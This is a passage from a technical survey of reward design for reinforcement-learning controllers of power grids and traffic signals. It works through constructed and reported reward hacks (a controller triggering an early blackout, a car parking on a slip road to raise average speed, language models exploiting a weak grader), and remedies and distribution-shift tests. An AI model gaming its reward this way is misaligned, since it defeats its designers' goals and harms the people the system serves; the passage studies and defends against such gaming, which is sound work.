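A lightly loaded line adds nearly 1 to the reward, and a line at its limit adds nothing. A line at 150 per cent of its limit also adds nothing, so the reward does not penalize further load on an overloaded line.

Suppose two identical lines run side by side and together carry 180 per cent of one line's limit. The controller can leave each at 90 per cent, or switch a substation so that one carries 130 per cent and the other 50. Five rewards score the choice as follows, before any rescaling:

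| Reward | Both lines at 90% | One at 130%, one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the sum of squared loads (Lerousseau) | −1.62 | −1.94 |
| Margin reward | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Margin reward plus an overload penalty (a 2020 entry) | 0.38 | −14.25 |
| Reward based on the most heavily loaded line | 1.10 | −0.60 |
| Sum of spare capacity, negative for overloads (RL2Grid) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The margin reward gives the dangerous arrangement almost twice the score of the safe one. It is Lerousseau's formula with a constant added and a cap at the limit, and the cap causes the wrong ranking. RL2Grid's overload term scores the two arrangements equally, because spare capacity on one line cancels an overload on another in a simple sum.

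A controller that looks ahead still has a reason to avoid the overload, because the line trips after three steps. But it loses no reward for an overload that it ends within ten minutes. This exploit is a constructed example, and the survey's experiments showed no sign of it. Van der Sar and colleagues trained controllers on six rewards, and on a grid without an opponent, those trained on the margin reward had the fewest overloads, in 0.008 per cent of steps.

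### When a blackout beats a normal day

In another constructed example, a designer who wants to keep operating costs down deducts 1 point from the controller's score for each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day. If there is a blackout, the controller loses a further 100 points and the episode ends. A controller that blacks out the grid on its first step scores −101, and one that avoids a blackout all day scores −288. The policy with the highest return therefore causes a blackout as soon as it can.

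The controller gets more reward by causing a blackout than by finishing the day until only 101 steps remain, at 15:35. From then on, finishing the day reduces its reward by no more than a blackout would. A controller that had kept the grid running until then, despite the earlier incentive to cause a blackout, would keep it running until midnight.

Discounting can hide the mistake. With a discount factor of 0.99, the day's costs add up to about 94 points, so keeping the grid running scores slightly better than a blackout. With 0.999, they add up to about 250, and the blackout scores better again. A designer who raised the discount factor to make the controller plan further ahead would bring the problem back without changing the reward.

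*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025) warns that if rewards are mostly negative, a controller may learn to crash the system early to stop the penalties from growing.

Raising the blackout penalty to 1,000 points makes an immediate blackout score −1,001, so surviving is clearly better. The penalty has to exceed all the points the agent could lose over the remaining steps, so a month-long episode, with more than 8,000 steps, needs a far larger penalty than a day-long one.

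The size of the penalty also sets how much the controller will spend to avoid risk. At 1,000 points, it will spend ten steps' worth of operating costs to reduce the chance of a blackout by one percentage point. At a million points, it will spend 10,000 steps' worth, which is more than the cost of running the grid for a month. A controller trained with the larger penalty could raise and lower power stations' output all day to guard against very unlikely blackouts.

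Very large penalties may also disrupt training. Van der Sar and colleagues added to the margin reward a penalty of 300 for a blackout and a bonus of 500 for finishing. Controllers trained without an opponent went from surviving 87 per cent of steps to 89, but those trained against an opponent fell from 58 per cent to 45 when tested without one. Nearly all the training runs against an opponent probably ended in the penalty, which would have taught the controllers little about which actions were better. According to a footnote in the survey, one team's slides described cutting the reward off at −10 to avoid "fear", although its code did something different.

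The other repair gives the controller a positive reward for every step the grid runs, equal to a constant $C$ minus the operating cost, and zero in a blackout. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) uses this form. With $C = 2$ and a cost of 1 per step, a controller earns 288 points if the grid survives the day and 0 if it blacks out immediately.

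This works only if $C$ is larger than the cost of every step. If costs rise to 3 on a cold evening, each step loses a point, and the controller again scores higher by allowing a blackout until the cold spell is nearly over. Setting $C$ at 100 leaves plenty of margin, but then saving money barely changes the total. Halving operating costs all day raises it from 28,512 to 28,656, less than the controller gains by surviving two more steps.

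The reward in Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues' own study is positive too. They define it using the cost of energy losses, but the price of electricity cancels out, leaving the total power customers receive divided by the total power generated. If losses are 2 per cent, the controller earns 0.98 a step, and halving the losses raises that by only about 1 per cent. The team that won an earlier round in 2020 used the same ratio minus 0.9, so halving the losses would raise its reward from 0.08 to 0.09. This makes savings easier to notice, but any step with losses above 10 per cent would score below zero. The team's penalty for a blackout was only 1 point, so if such steps continued for long enough, a blackout would again score higher than keeping the grid running.

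The simplest positive reward ignores costs and gives 1 point per step. Baidu's entry, which won both tracks of the later 2020 competition, was rewarded only for survival time. Marot and colleagues report that none of the entrants earned the points for reducing energy losses, and wondered whether the task was too hard or the incentive too weak.

A reward for survival alone can also give a controller too little information to learn from. In *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (2021), a controller received +1 for each step survived and −1 for a failure. After 5,000 training episodes, it still could not run a 14-bus grid for more than 50 steps. The paper attributes this partly to the reward not reflecting the need to keep line flows below a limit. In the survey's experiments, a constant reward worked as well as most others, and the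 controller survived 88 per cent of steps. That controller had to act only when a line was close to its limit, which may have made useful actions easier to find.

### Why doing nothing is hard to beat

Most of the time a grid needs no intervention. Lehna and colleagues describe the large competition grid as quite stable in its base topology. Every switching action carries some risk and starts a cooldown. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that a relatively conservative policy was best for keeping the grid running longer, even for extreme events.

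Van der Sar and colleagues tested a controller that did nothing on a 14-substation grid. Lines were overloaded in only about 0.2 per cent of steps, so doing nothing was fine at almost every step. But the controller survived 21 per cent of the available steps and never completed an episode, because an overload eventually occurred that needed a response.

Designers use a fixed rule that takes no action until a line nears its limit, often at 95 per cent, and then lets the learned policy choose. Such rules were common among the leading entries in 2020, and *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) still uses one.

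Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods with and without two rules that they developed with grid operators. The idle rule does nothing while all lines are below 95 per cent. The recovery rule also uses quiet periods to return the grid to its original topology, one substation at a time. The results for PPO, on the easiest set of topology actions, show the average share of a month that the grid survived:

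| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and an opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, an opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the three larger grids, the best of these results is less than nine days. PPO also failed to last the month when it changed generation instead of topology, surviving for between 8 and 25 per cent of it across the four grids.

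The rules can make a learned policy look much better than it is. On the smallest grid, DQN survived 7 per cent of the month without rules and 86 per cent with the idle rule, although the versions with rules had fewer training steps. A reader who saw only the second figure might credit the neural network with a result that came largely from the rule, which is a single line of code. A tester can measure what the network adds by keeping the rule and replacing the network with something simpler.

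The choice of test weeks can make a policy look better than it is in the same way. If nine weeks out of ten need no intervention, a policy that never acts completes 90 per cent of the weeks, and so does a policy that acts only in the week that needs it but takes the wrong action. The competition score corrects for this by setting the do-nothing result to zero in each scenario.

Some designers also reward the controller for doing nothing. The entry that won the 2023 competition gave it 4 points for each step on which it took no action, plus a line-load term worth at most 2, and subtracted 10 for a blackout. With a line at 110 per cent, doing nothing earns 3.8 points, while an action that brings the load down to 90 per cent earns 1.1. Acting usually earns more over the whole episode, because the controller then gets 5.1 points for each later step on which it does nothing. With only two steps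 left, though, ignoring the overload earns 7.6 points, compared with 6.2 for fixing it, and the line has no time to trip before the simulation stops. A real grid would keep running, and an operator would have to deal with the overload.

### What changing the reward achieved

Marchesini and colleagues also tried setting limits separately from the reward. One version limited line overloads, and another forbade losing customers or splitting the grid. Their method adds a penalty for breaking a limit and raises it while violations continue. Even on the 14-substation grid, this controller failed to learn effective control and often broke its limits. Its overloads were worse than those of controllers with no such limits. These results suggest poor training rather than specification gaming.

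The survey compared six rewards and found little difference in survival, except when controllers were trained against an opponent and tested without one. Without an opponent, controllers survived between 84 and 89 per cent of steps, averaged over five training runs for each reward. With an opponent in both training and testing, they survived about 6 per cent, whichever reward was used. When the opponent was present only in training, survival ranged from 45 to 74 per cent depending on the reward.

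Other design choices mattered more. Having the controller act only when a line's load reached 99 per cent of its limit, instead of 95, raised survival from 87 to 97 per cent. Showing the controller only the line loads raised survival to 96 per cent.

None of the learned controllers beat a greedy search, which simulates every available action one step ahead and picks the one that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line. Without an opponent, the search completed every episode. With one, it survived 9.0 per cent of steps, or 9.9 per cent when limited to a short list of well-chosen actions, while the best learned controller survived 8.6 per cent. The search took about 370 milliseconds per decision and the learned policy about two, so learning may still have an advantage on large grids, where simulating every action takes too long. But the second- and third-placed entries in the 2022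 competition used no learned policy.

These experiments allowed only topology changes and evaluated controllers mainly by how long they kept the grid running, so they provide little evidence about rewards for redispatch. A controller that spends more than necessary on redispatch can keep the grid running just as long as one that doesn't.

### Observed, anticipated and constructed exploits

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues anticipated the risk of a deliberate blackout and designed against it, but they did not observe one. The overload hidden by the margin reward and the overload left for the end of the episode are constructed from published formulas.

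RL2Grid provides the closest thing to an observed case. Operators prefer to keep the starting topology in normal conditions, but Marchesini and colleagues found that successful controllers tended to actively reconfigure the grid. The reward gave the controllers no incentive to restore the starting topology. It is an inference that the changes were unwelcome, since they kept the grid running and an operator might accept an unfamiliar layout in return.

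In the 2021 competition, controllers could raise an alarm when they needed a human operator, and they scored points if a blackout followed within a suitable time. The organisers also anticipated that a controller could collect these points by raising the alarm constantly, so they gave each one a limited budget for the operator's attention.

Similar loopholes are easy to construct for other grid tasks. Suppose a voltage controller minimises the average deviation across 100 points on a network, and customers' equipment tolerates deviations of up to 10 per cent. Leaving one point 12 per cent too high and the rest exactly right gives an average of 0.12 per cent. Keeping every point within 1 per cent could give an average as high as 1 per cent, so the controller scores better by damaging one customer's equipment. A battery controller rewarded for each day's trading profit has an incentive to sell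 all its stored energy before midnight, even if the grid will need it the next morning. Penalising the worst voltage and putting a value on the charge left at midnight would remove these incentives.

### In the control room

The competitions were meant to help grid operators, not to produce a controller that runs a grid alone. Lerousseau wanted a policy that would propose several remedies for an operator to choose from, and Marot and colleagues also envisaged assistants rather than a fully autonomous system. Even in the simulator, all the learned controllers among the leading 2020 entries checked the actions they ranked highest by simulation before choosing one.

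Advisory tools at European transmission operators also suggest changes and leave a person to decide whether to make them. These tools do not need a learned policy, since a search through simulated topology changes can produce the same kind of suggestions. Their use in a control room is therefore not in itself evidence that reinforcement learning works there.

Trials of learned voltage control have been reported from a working control centre in Jiangsu, in eastern China. This is a step beyond testing in Grid2Op, but it does not by itself mean that the control was closed-loop, with the controller's outputs changing real equipment without a person approving each one, because operators can run such software on live data alongside their existing controls and decide whether to apply its settings.

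Human approval would stop the crudest exploits, since no operator would knowingly accept an action that blacks out the grid. It offers less protection against an action that relieves the current overload but leaves the grid in a fragile topology, particularly if the operator has only a few minutes to judge it.

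## Checking whether stronger training exploits the reward

A controller can behave well under a flawed reward because its training was too weak for it to exploit the flaw. With a larger network, more training or finer control of the equipment, the same reward may produce much worse behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in simulation by holding the reward fixed and varying the strength of training. Several later studies have tested remedies on the same tasks.

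### Four flawed rewards for traffic

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting lockdown rules in an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. Four were for traffic. The cars drove in Flow, a simulator built on SUMO, on one of two road layouts. In the merge, cars from a slip road join a highway. In the bottleneck, a road narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. The bottleneck carries 10 to 20 ordinary cars and one to four cars that the policy controls.

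The ordinary cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy set the acceleration of each remaining car, given the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

The true objective was a short journey with little speeding up and slowing down. Pan and colleagues put this into a formula, the true reward, which they used to score the trained policies but not to train them. They trained with PPO on one of four proxies:

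| Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Average speed in place of travel time | Wrong concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, suddenly |

A misweighted reward contains the right measures in the wrong proportions. A reward with the wrong concept, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological misspecification, uses a different measure to represent the same goal. A reward with the wrong scope covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, if a city measured speed only on its highways, a controller could raise the measured speed by pushing congestion onto local streets. The earlier example of sensors that covered only 50 metres of a side-road queue has the same flaw.

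Pan and colleagues varied the strength of training by changing the width and depth of the neural networks. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. The proxy reward generally rose with network size, but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, including the three in traffic, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular size as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

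Larger networks did not always lower the true reward. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, so both rewards rose. Some policies, however, earned a high proxy reward through a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the clock kept running.

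### Why it pays to stop one car

When the merge task rewarded average speed instead of travel time, small networks learned to join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, but large networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there.

Suppose 21 cars each have a kilometre to drive, and one of them is on the slip road. If that car merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres a second. If it stops permanently, the other 20 don't have to make room and can travel at 25. The simulation ends after 270 seconds, so the stopped car's journey counts as 270 seconds.

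| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of all 21 cars | 22 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average travel time of all 21 cars | 45 s | 51 s |
| Average travel time of cars that arrive | 45 s | 40 s |

The proxy reward rises by 8 per cent even though one driver never arrives. Stopping that driver's car lowers the cars' total speed by 22 metres a second, and the other 20 cars make up for this if each speeds up by 1.1 metres a second. With 100 other cars, each would need to speed up by only 0.22 metres a second.

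Average travel time looks better here if it leaves out cars that never arrive, as it did for the signal controller that had the shortest average travel time but let few cars through. The result also depends on how long the simulation runs. The 20 moving cars save about 110 seconds in total, so the blockage raises average travel time only if the simulation runs for more than about 155 seconds, and a two-minute test would still show an improvement.

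The reason small networks merged is less clear. Stopping does not require a large network, since always braking would be enough. Size probably affected which policies training could find more than which policies the network could represent. If so, a designer cannot rule out an exploit by arguing that the network is too small for it. To test detectors of bad policies on this reward, Pan and colleagues chose as their trusted example a policy with a single hidden layer of four units.

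### Other ways to strengthen training

In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the size of the neural network fixed and varied how precisely it could control acceleration. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, so a smaller step gave finer control. As control became finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, so the decline would not have shown up in the training score.

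In the Atari game, the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement. With longer training, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. A designer who stopped early would have seen both rising and might reasonably have concluded that more training would help.

### What correlation can and cannot show

One precaution is to check that the proxy rises and falls with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 simulated runs, first with less than 1 per cent of training complete and again at the point in training with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but still high in most cases. It was negative only for the merge with average speed as the proxy. It was positive for the other two harmful traffic proxies, so this check would have missed them.

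A correlation describes only the situations the policy reaches during measurement. Early in training, the policy rarely if ever leaves a car on the slip road for minutes at a time. As long as every car keeps moving, higher speeds mean shorter journeys, so the proxy looks excellent. More runs of the same policy would make the estimated correlation more precise but wouldn't show what happens when a car stops.

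The correlation can stay high even after training has found the exploit. In the 21-car example, suppose the merging car stops in every run and the speed of the others varies from 24 to 26 metres a second. Average speed then varies from 22.9 to 24.8 metres a second, and average travel time falls from about 53 seconds to about 49 as speed rises. The two measures rank the runs almost identically, but every run has a longer average travel time than the 45 seconds achieved by merging, and detecting that loss requires a comparison with a different policy.

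*Correlated Proxies* uses this comparison to define reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and counts a reward as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Average speed was a reasonable proxy under human-like driving in the merge, since higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation, but they measured it under different policies, so the two results are consistent.

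The definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal and sets a clear threshold for failure. A policy does not count as hacking merely because it falls short of the best possible result. But the threshold depends on the base policy, and if that policy is bad enough, almost no policy would count as hacking.

### Staying close to human driving

*Correlated Proxies* also proposes a remedy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so a penalty for entering situations that are rare under human driving should discourage the exploit. Training then maximises

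$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}$$

where $J(\pi, \tilde{R})$ is the average proxy reward of the policy $\pi$, discounted over time, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ records how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the policy, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ does the same for the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far apart they are:

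$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right]$$

Suppose a human driver spends 0.1 per cent of the time stationary on the slip road. If a policy spends 1 per cent of its time stationary there and otherwise drives as a human would, the square root in the penalty is about 0.3. If it spends half its time there, the square root is about 16. The penalty is therefore small for slight departures from human driving but very large for parking on the slip road.

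Nobody can calculate these frequencies exactly in a large simulation, so the method trains a second network to predict which of the two policies a situation came from, and uses its output to estimate the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}$.

In the merge, the true reward was based on commute time, and scores closer to zero were better. Human-like driving scored −2.28 thousand. Training on average speed with no penalty scored −57.38 thousand, about 25 times as bad, even though the policy started by imitating human driving. Adding the best penalty brought the score to −1.15 thousand, while training directly on the true reward reached −0.93 thousand. The penalty therefore prevented the exploit and also achieved over 80 per cent of the improvement on human driving that came from training on the true reward.

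These results depend heavily on $\lambda$. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, for the penalty described above and for a simpler one that compares only the actions the two policies would take in the same situation:

| Weight of penalty, $\lambda$ | Penalty on situations and actions | Penalty on actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 | −60.43 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 | −62.01 |
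| 0.00004 | −1.15 | −50.84 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 | −1.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 | −1.70 |

Halving the weight from 0.00002 to 0.00001 brings the exploit back. Even at 0.00002, results varied greatly across the five runs, presumably because some still blocked the slip road. The actions-only penalty also works in the merge, but needs a higher weight.

A designer who does not know the true reward cannot use a table like this one to choose the best weight. The theory behind the method sets $\lambda$ to $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, here 0.0002. The correlation $r$ is also unknown in practice, but $\lambda$ can never exceed $\sigma$. With $\lambda = \sigma$, the most cautious setting, the score was −1.85 thousand, which is still better than human driving. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task.

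The remedy can also fail at every weight. Suppose a safe base policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a better policy earns 12 and an exploit earns 20, and their penalties before weighting are 0, 5 and 6. The better policy beats the exploit only if $\lambda$ is above 8, but it beats the base policy only if $\lambda$ is below 0.4. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for suitable weights in several gridworlds, simple tasks in which an agent moves around a grid. In many cases, no weight worked. The merge is a favourable case for the remedy because good driving is much more like human driving than a permanent stop is.

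### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the 2024 method chose its best settings by looking at the true reward, which a real designer could not do. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that still has correlation $r$ with the proxy. Leaving out constants, this amounts to maximising

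$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde{R}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde{R}]^2}$$

with the proxy $\tilde{R}$ rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The formula resembles the earlier one, except that it subtracts the square of the proxy gain from the divergence. In effect, the policy pays only for the part of its departure from human driving that the gain in proxy reward does not account for.

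The merge experiment used a proxy with weights of 1 on speed, 1 on acceleration and 0.1 on the gap between cars. The true reward was the same, except that it used commute time instead of speed. The researchers tried several values of $r$ and, without using the true reward, chose 0.3 because it gave the best worst-case result.

Liu and colleagues' policies did better than the 2024 method in the worst case, as would be expected from a method trained for it, and about as well on the true reward. The worst-case score left out runs that entered situations the base policy never visited, where a policy is most likely to find exploits. Liu and colleagues reported separately how much time policies spent in such situations. Their broader test is more persuasive. They drew 1,000 sets of weights at random for each level of correlation, and their policies had a higher average reward and varied less over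 a wide range of levels.

They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. Its second network had too little training to estimate the ratios accurately, so some policies still drifted into situations that human-like driving never produced. More training for that network reduced the problem considerably.

A variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known measures and reports the weights that would hurt the policy most. A designer can use these weights to see which part of the reward is easiest to exploit. The variant loses much of its advantage when the true reward contains a measure that is not among the known ones, as when a designer uses speed and forgets travel time.

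### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Another approach is to correct the reward itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction $g$:

$$\hat{r} = \tilde{r}_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

Each round starts by training a policy on the current reward. The method then pairs runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy, here one that imitates human driving, and collects judgments of which run in each pair is better. A neural network learns a correction to the reward that fits these judgments, and the next round starts with the corrected reward.

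Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method is designed to make small, targeted ones. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the correction changes the reward as little as possible. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the correction generally lowers the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the better one. In the merge, the proxy ranks the blocked slip road above ordinary driving and the comparison ranks it below, so the correction reduces the reward for blocking. Raising the reward for ordinary driving would also fix the ranking, but could teach the policy to copy the reference driver instead of improving on it.

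The merge task compared each of 19 runs from one policy with each of 19 runs from the other, for 361 comparisons a round. A program judged each pair using the true reward with some random error, so the experiment does not show whether people would judge the runs correctly. People would probably notice a car parked on a slip road, but could easily miss a slight increase in braking spread over many cars.

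The repaired reward produced policies that beat human-like driving. But in the merge task, the repair method did not beat every rival by a statistically significant margin, and after two rounds it only matched a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. Its advantages were clearer on the other three tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than before. Performance did not decline in the merge task, but it eventually deteriorated in the insulin task, so a repaired reward needs the same checks as the original.

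### How far the evidence goes

All the traffic results come from simulations of small networks, with rewards that researchers misspecified on purpose. *Correlated Proxies* also tuned its training settings so that exploitation would occur when no penalty was applied. This is a sensible way to test remedies, but the experiments cannot show how often an ordinary designer's reward would fail.

Results from much larger networks outside traffic give only partial support for the effect of size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on a medical task, using rewards from a weak automatic grader. A stronger panel of graders rated the larger models' answers higher, but exploitation persisted in those models. Among the points that the weak grader newly credited during training, the share that the panel rejected grew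 at a similar rate at all three sizes.

### A procedure for checking a reward

A designer can use the method of these experiments before using a controller, first choosing measures that are not in the reward and writing them down before training. For a merge, these might be the longest journey, the number of cars that never arrive, and the average travel time with unfinished journeys included. For a signal, they might include the longest red on each approach. The simulation must run long enough for a stranded driver to affect the figures.

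The next step is to train controllers of several strengths on the same reward. Network size should vary by a factor of at least 100, and training length and how finely the controller can adjust its actions should vary separately. At least one version should be stronger than the controller intended for use, because a sudden change in behaviour could otherwise lie just beyond the range tested. Each version needs several training runs, since the same settings can produce a good policy in one run and a policy that blocks a slip road in the next.

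The designer then plots the proxy reward and the other measures against strength, alongside the results of the conventional controller or human driving. A fall in any of the other measures needs an explanation even if the proxy reward is flat, as it was in the test of finer actions. A sudden rise in the proxy reward is also worth investigating, although the larger network may just be better at the job.

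Wherever a curve jumps, someone should watch recordings of the policies on either side of the jump. The numbers may show only that travel time got worse, while a recording of the merge shows a car stopped on the slip road. If the designer then adds travel time to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit how travel time is measured, so the next round of checks will need a different measure.

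## Testing the controller under conditions it was not trained on

Checks on the reward compare policies under the same conditions. At a real junction or on a real grid, demand changes, sensors fail and lines go out of service, so a controller may do badly even if nobody found a flaw in its reward. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested learned signal controllers under changed conditions on ten simulated road networks. Every kind of change worsened performance, and many of the remedies helped in some cases and did harm in others.

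### Five kinds of change

| What changes | At a junction | On a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A concert fills a side street that is usually quiet | A heatwave turns on air conditioners across a region |
| Dynamics behind the same observation | Snow makes drivers pull away slowly, so ten queuing cars need a longer green | Line loads look normal at dusk, but solar output is about to collapse |
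| Sensors | A detector reports an empty lane while cars queue on it | A load reading freezes at 80 per cent while the real load passes 100 |
| Layout | Roadworks close a turning lane | A line is out for maintenance |
| Simulator error | Simulated drivers follow one second apart, and real ones two | A simplified power-flow model underestimates the load on a line |

Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, use the term covariate shift for a change in the mix of observations that leaves the right response to each one the same. A designer can then add the missing cases to the training set. In concept shift, the same observation leads to a different outcome. For example, a controller that sees only queue lengths cannot tell a snowy road from a dry one, so more training can at best teach it a compromise.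 Changed demand can cause both kinds of shift, because three cars on a side street call for a different response when forty more are on their way from a concert.

Sensor faults are harder to notice when a controller has few inputs. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) found that their grid controller learned fastest when its only inputs were line loads. If one of those readings froze, the controller would have no voltage or generation figures to check it against. Sensors can also drift slowly, as they do in chiller plants. CCAT, a US transport research centre, says in *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* that false vehicle reports can also mislead a learned signal controller, whereas a fixed-time plan ignores them.

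### Measuring the shift: the MetaLight study

Taschin and colleagues tested MetaLight, a 2020 method that trains a signal controller on many traffic patterns so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. They measured how far each test pattern was from training with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i P_{\text{train}}(i) \ln \frac{P_{\text{train}}(i)}{P_{\text{test}}(i)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of all vehicles that make movement $i$, such as turning left from the north. Suppose that in training 80 per cent of cars used the main road and 20 per cent the side road. If the split is 50–50 once the controller is in use, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A change to 70–30 gives about 0.03, and no change gives zero. Real traffic can shift as much as in the 50–50 case within a day. For the counts that Taschin and colleagues report at a junction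 in Orem, Utah, the divergence is about 0.21 for the change from the morning peak to the evening peak.

The training set had 25 patterns, all variations on five basic ones. In test scenarios 1 to 3 the flows on individual movements varied more than in training. Scenarios 4 and 5 kept the proportions closer to training but raised total traffic by 30 per cent. The table gives average travel times in seconds:

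| Scenario | Controller trained for the scenario | MetaLight after adapting | Ordinary controller, not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 97 | 85 |
| 2 | 85 | 96 | 83 |
| 3 | 96 | 101 | 106 |
| 4 | 110 | 116 | 124 |
| 5 | 147 | 153 | 245 |

MetaLight did worst in scenario 1, where the divergence was 0.209 and journeys took 22 per cent longer than with a controller trained for that traffic. Its results stayed fairly steady up to a divergence of about 0.12. An ordinary controller with no adaptation beat it in scenarios 1 and 2, but in scenario 5 that controller's journeys took 66 per cent longer than necessary.

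In tests based on the Orem counts, MetaLight handled the morning and midday peaks but not the evening one. Evening journeys under MetaLight took an average of 96 seconds after training on the morning peak and 90 after training on the midday peak, compared with 87 and 85 under the best alternative.

The KL divergence uses only proportions, so it stays at zero if traffic doubles on every movement. Hourly totals also hide short surges. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, therefore compare traffic in five-minute intervals. If $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of cars making a movement in the same interval of two scenarios, the interval counts as different when

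$$\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{a+b}} > 5$$

and the distance between the scenarios is the number of such intervals. Suppose 240 cars an hour normally arrive evenly, 20 in each interval, but after a football match they all come in three intervals of 80. The hourly total is the same, so the KL divergence is zero. The new measure gives a distance of 3, one for each crowded interval.

Taschin and Tonguz trained or calibrated a controller for each of 20 simulated scenarios and ran each controller in all 20. Under both learned and vehicle-actuated control, travel times rose as the test scenario grew more distant from the original one, and this relationship was stronger for learned control. The new measure of distance between scenarios predicted the rise much better than the KL divergence did. They suggest that ordinary controllers follow broad traffic patterns, while learned controllers fit their training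 traffic closely and degrade more sharply when the traffic changes.

### Training on several demand patterns

The obvious response is to train on more varied traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* tried this at a simulated crossroads with all eight phases, training one controller on demand pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C. It compared both with vehicle-actuated control, whose timings were optimised afresh for each test pattern. That is a demanding standard, since a city cannot retime its signals for every unusual traffic pattern.

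On pattern A, both learned controllers cut average delay on every movement, by 11 to 32 per cent. On pattern D, which was new to both, the controller trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both straight ahead and turning left. The controller trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements.

The study scores the difference between two patterns on a scale where 0 means identical. Pattern D differs from A by 0.603 but from B by only 0.349. The three-pattern controller had therefore trained on a pattern much closer to D, which may explain part of its advantage. On pattern E, which differs from A by 0.216, the two controllers did about equally well.

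In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) used a second learner to select difficult training traffic. They first trained controllers for nine junctions, on a grid modelled on central Athens, with traffic spread evenly over all the entrances. They then trained the second learner, a neural network, to mix eight demand patterns every ten minutes so that vehicles would wait as long as possible. Finally, they froze that network and trained the controllers further on the traffic it selected.

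| Measure | Before the extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of queued vehicles, worst pattern | 105 | 51 |
| Average speed, worst pattern | 4.7 m/s | 6.5 m/s |
| Average number of queued vehicles, unseen pattern based on Sioux Falls | 66 | 38 |

Before the extra training, the controllers had their longest queues on the one pattern taken from real Athens traffic. After it, the longest average queue was 51 per cent shorter and the lowest average speed was 38 per cent higher. Queues shortened in every pattern, not only the worst one.

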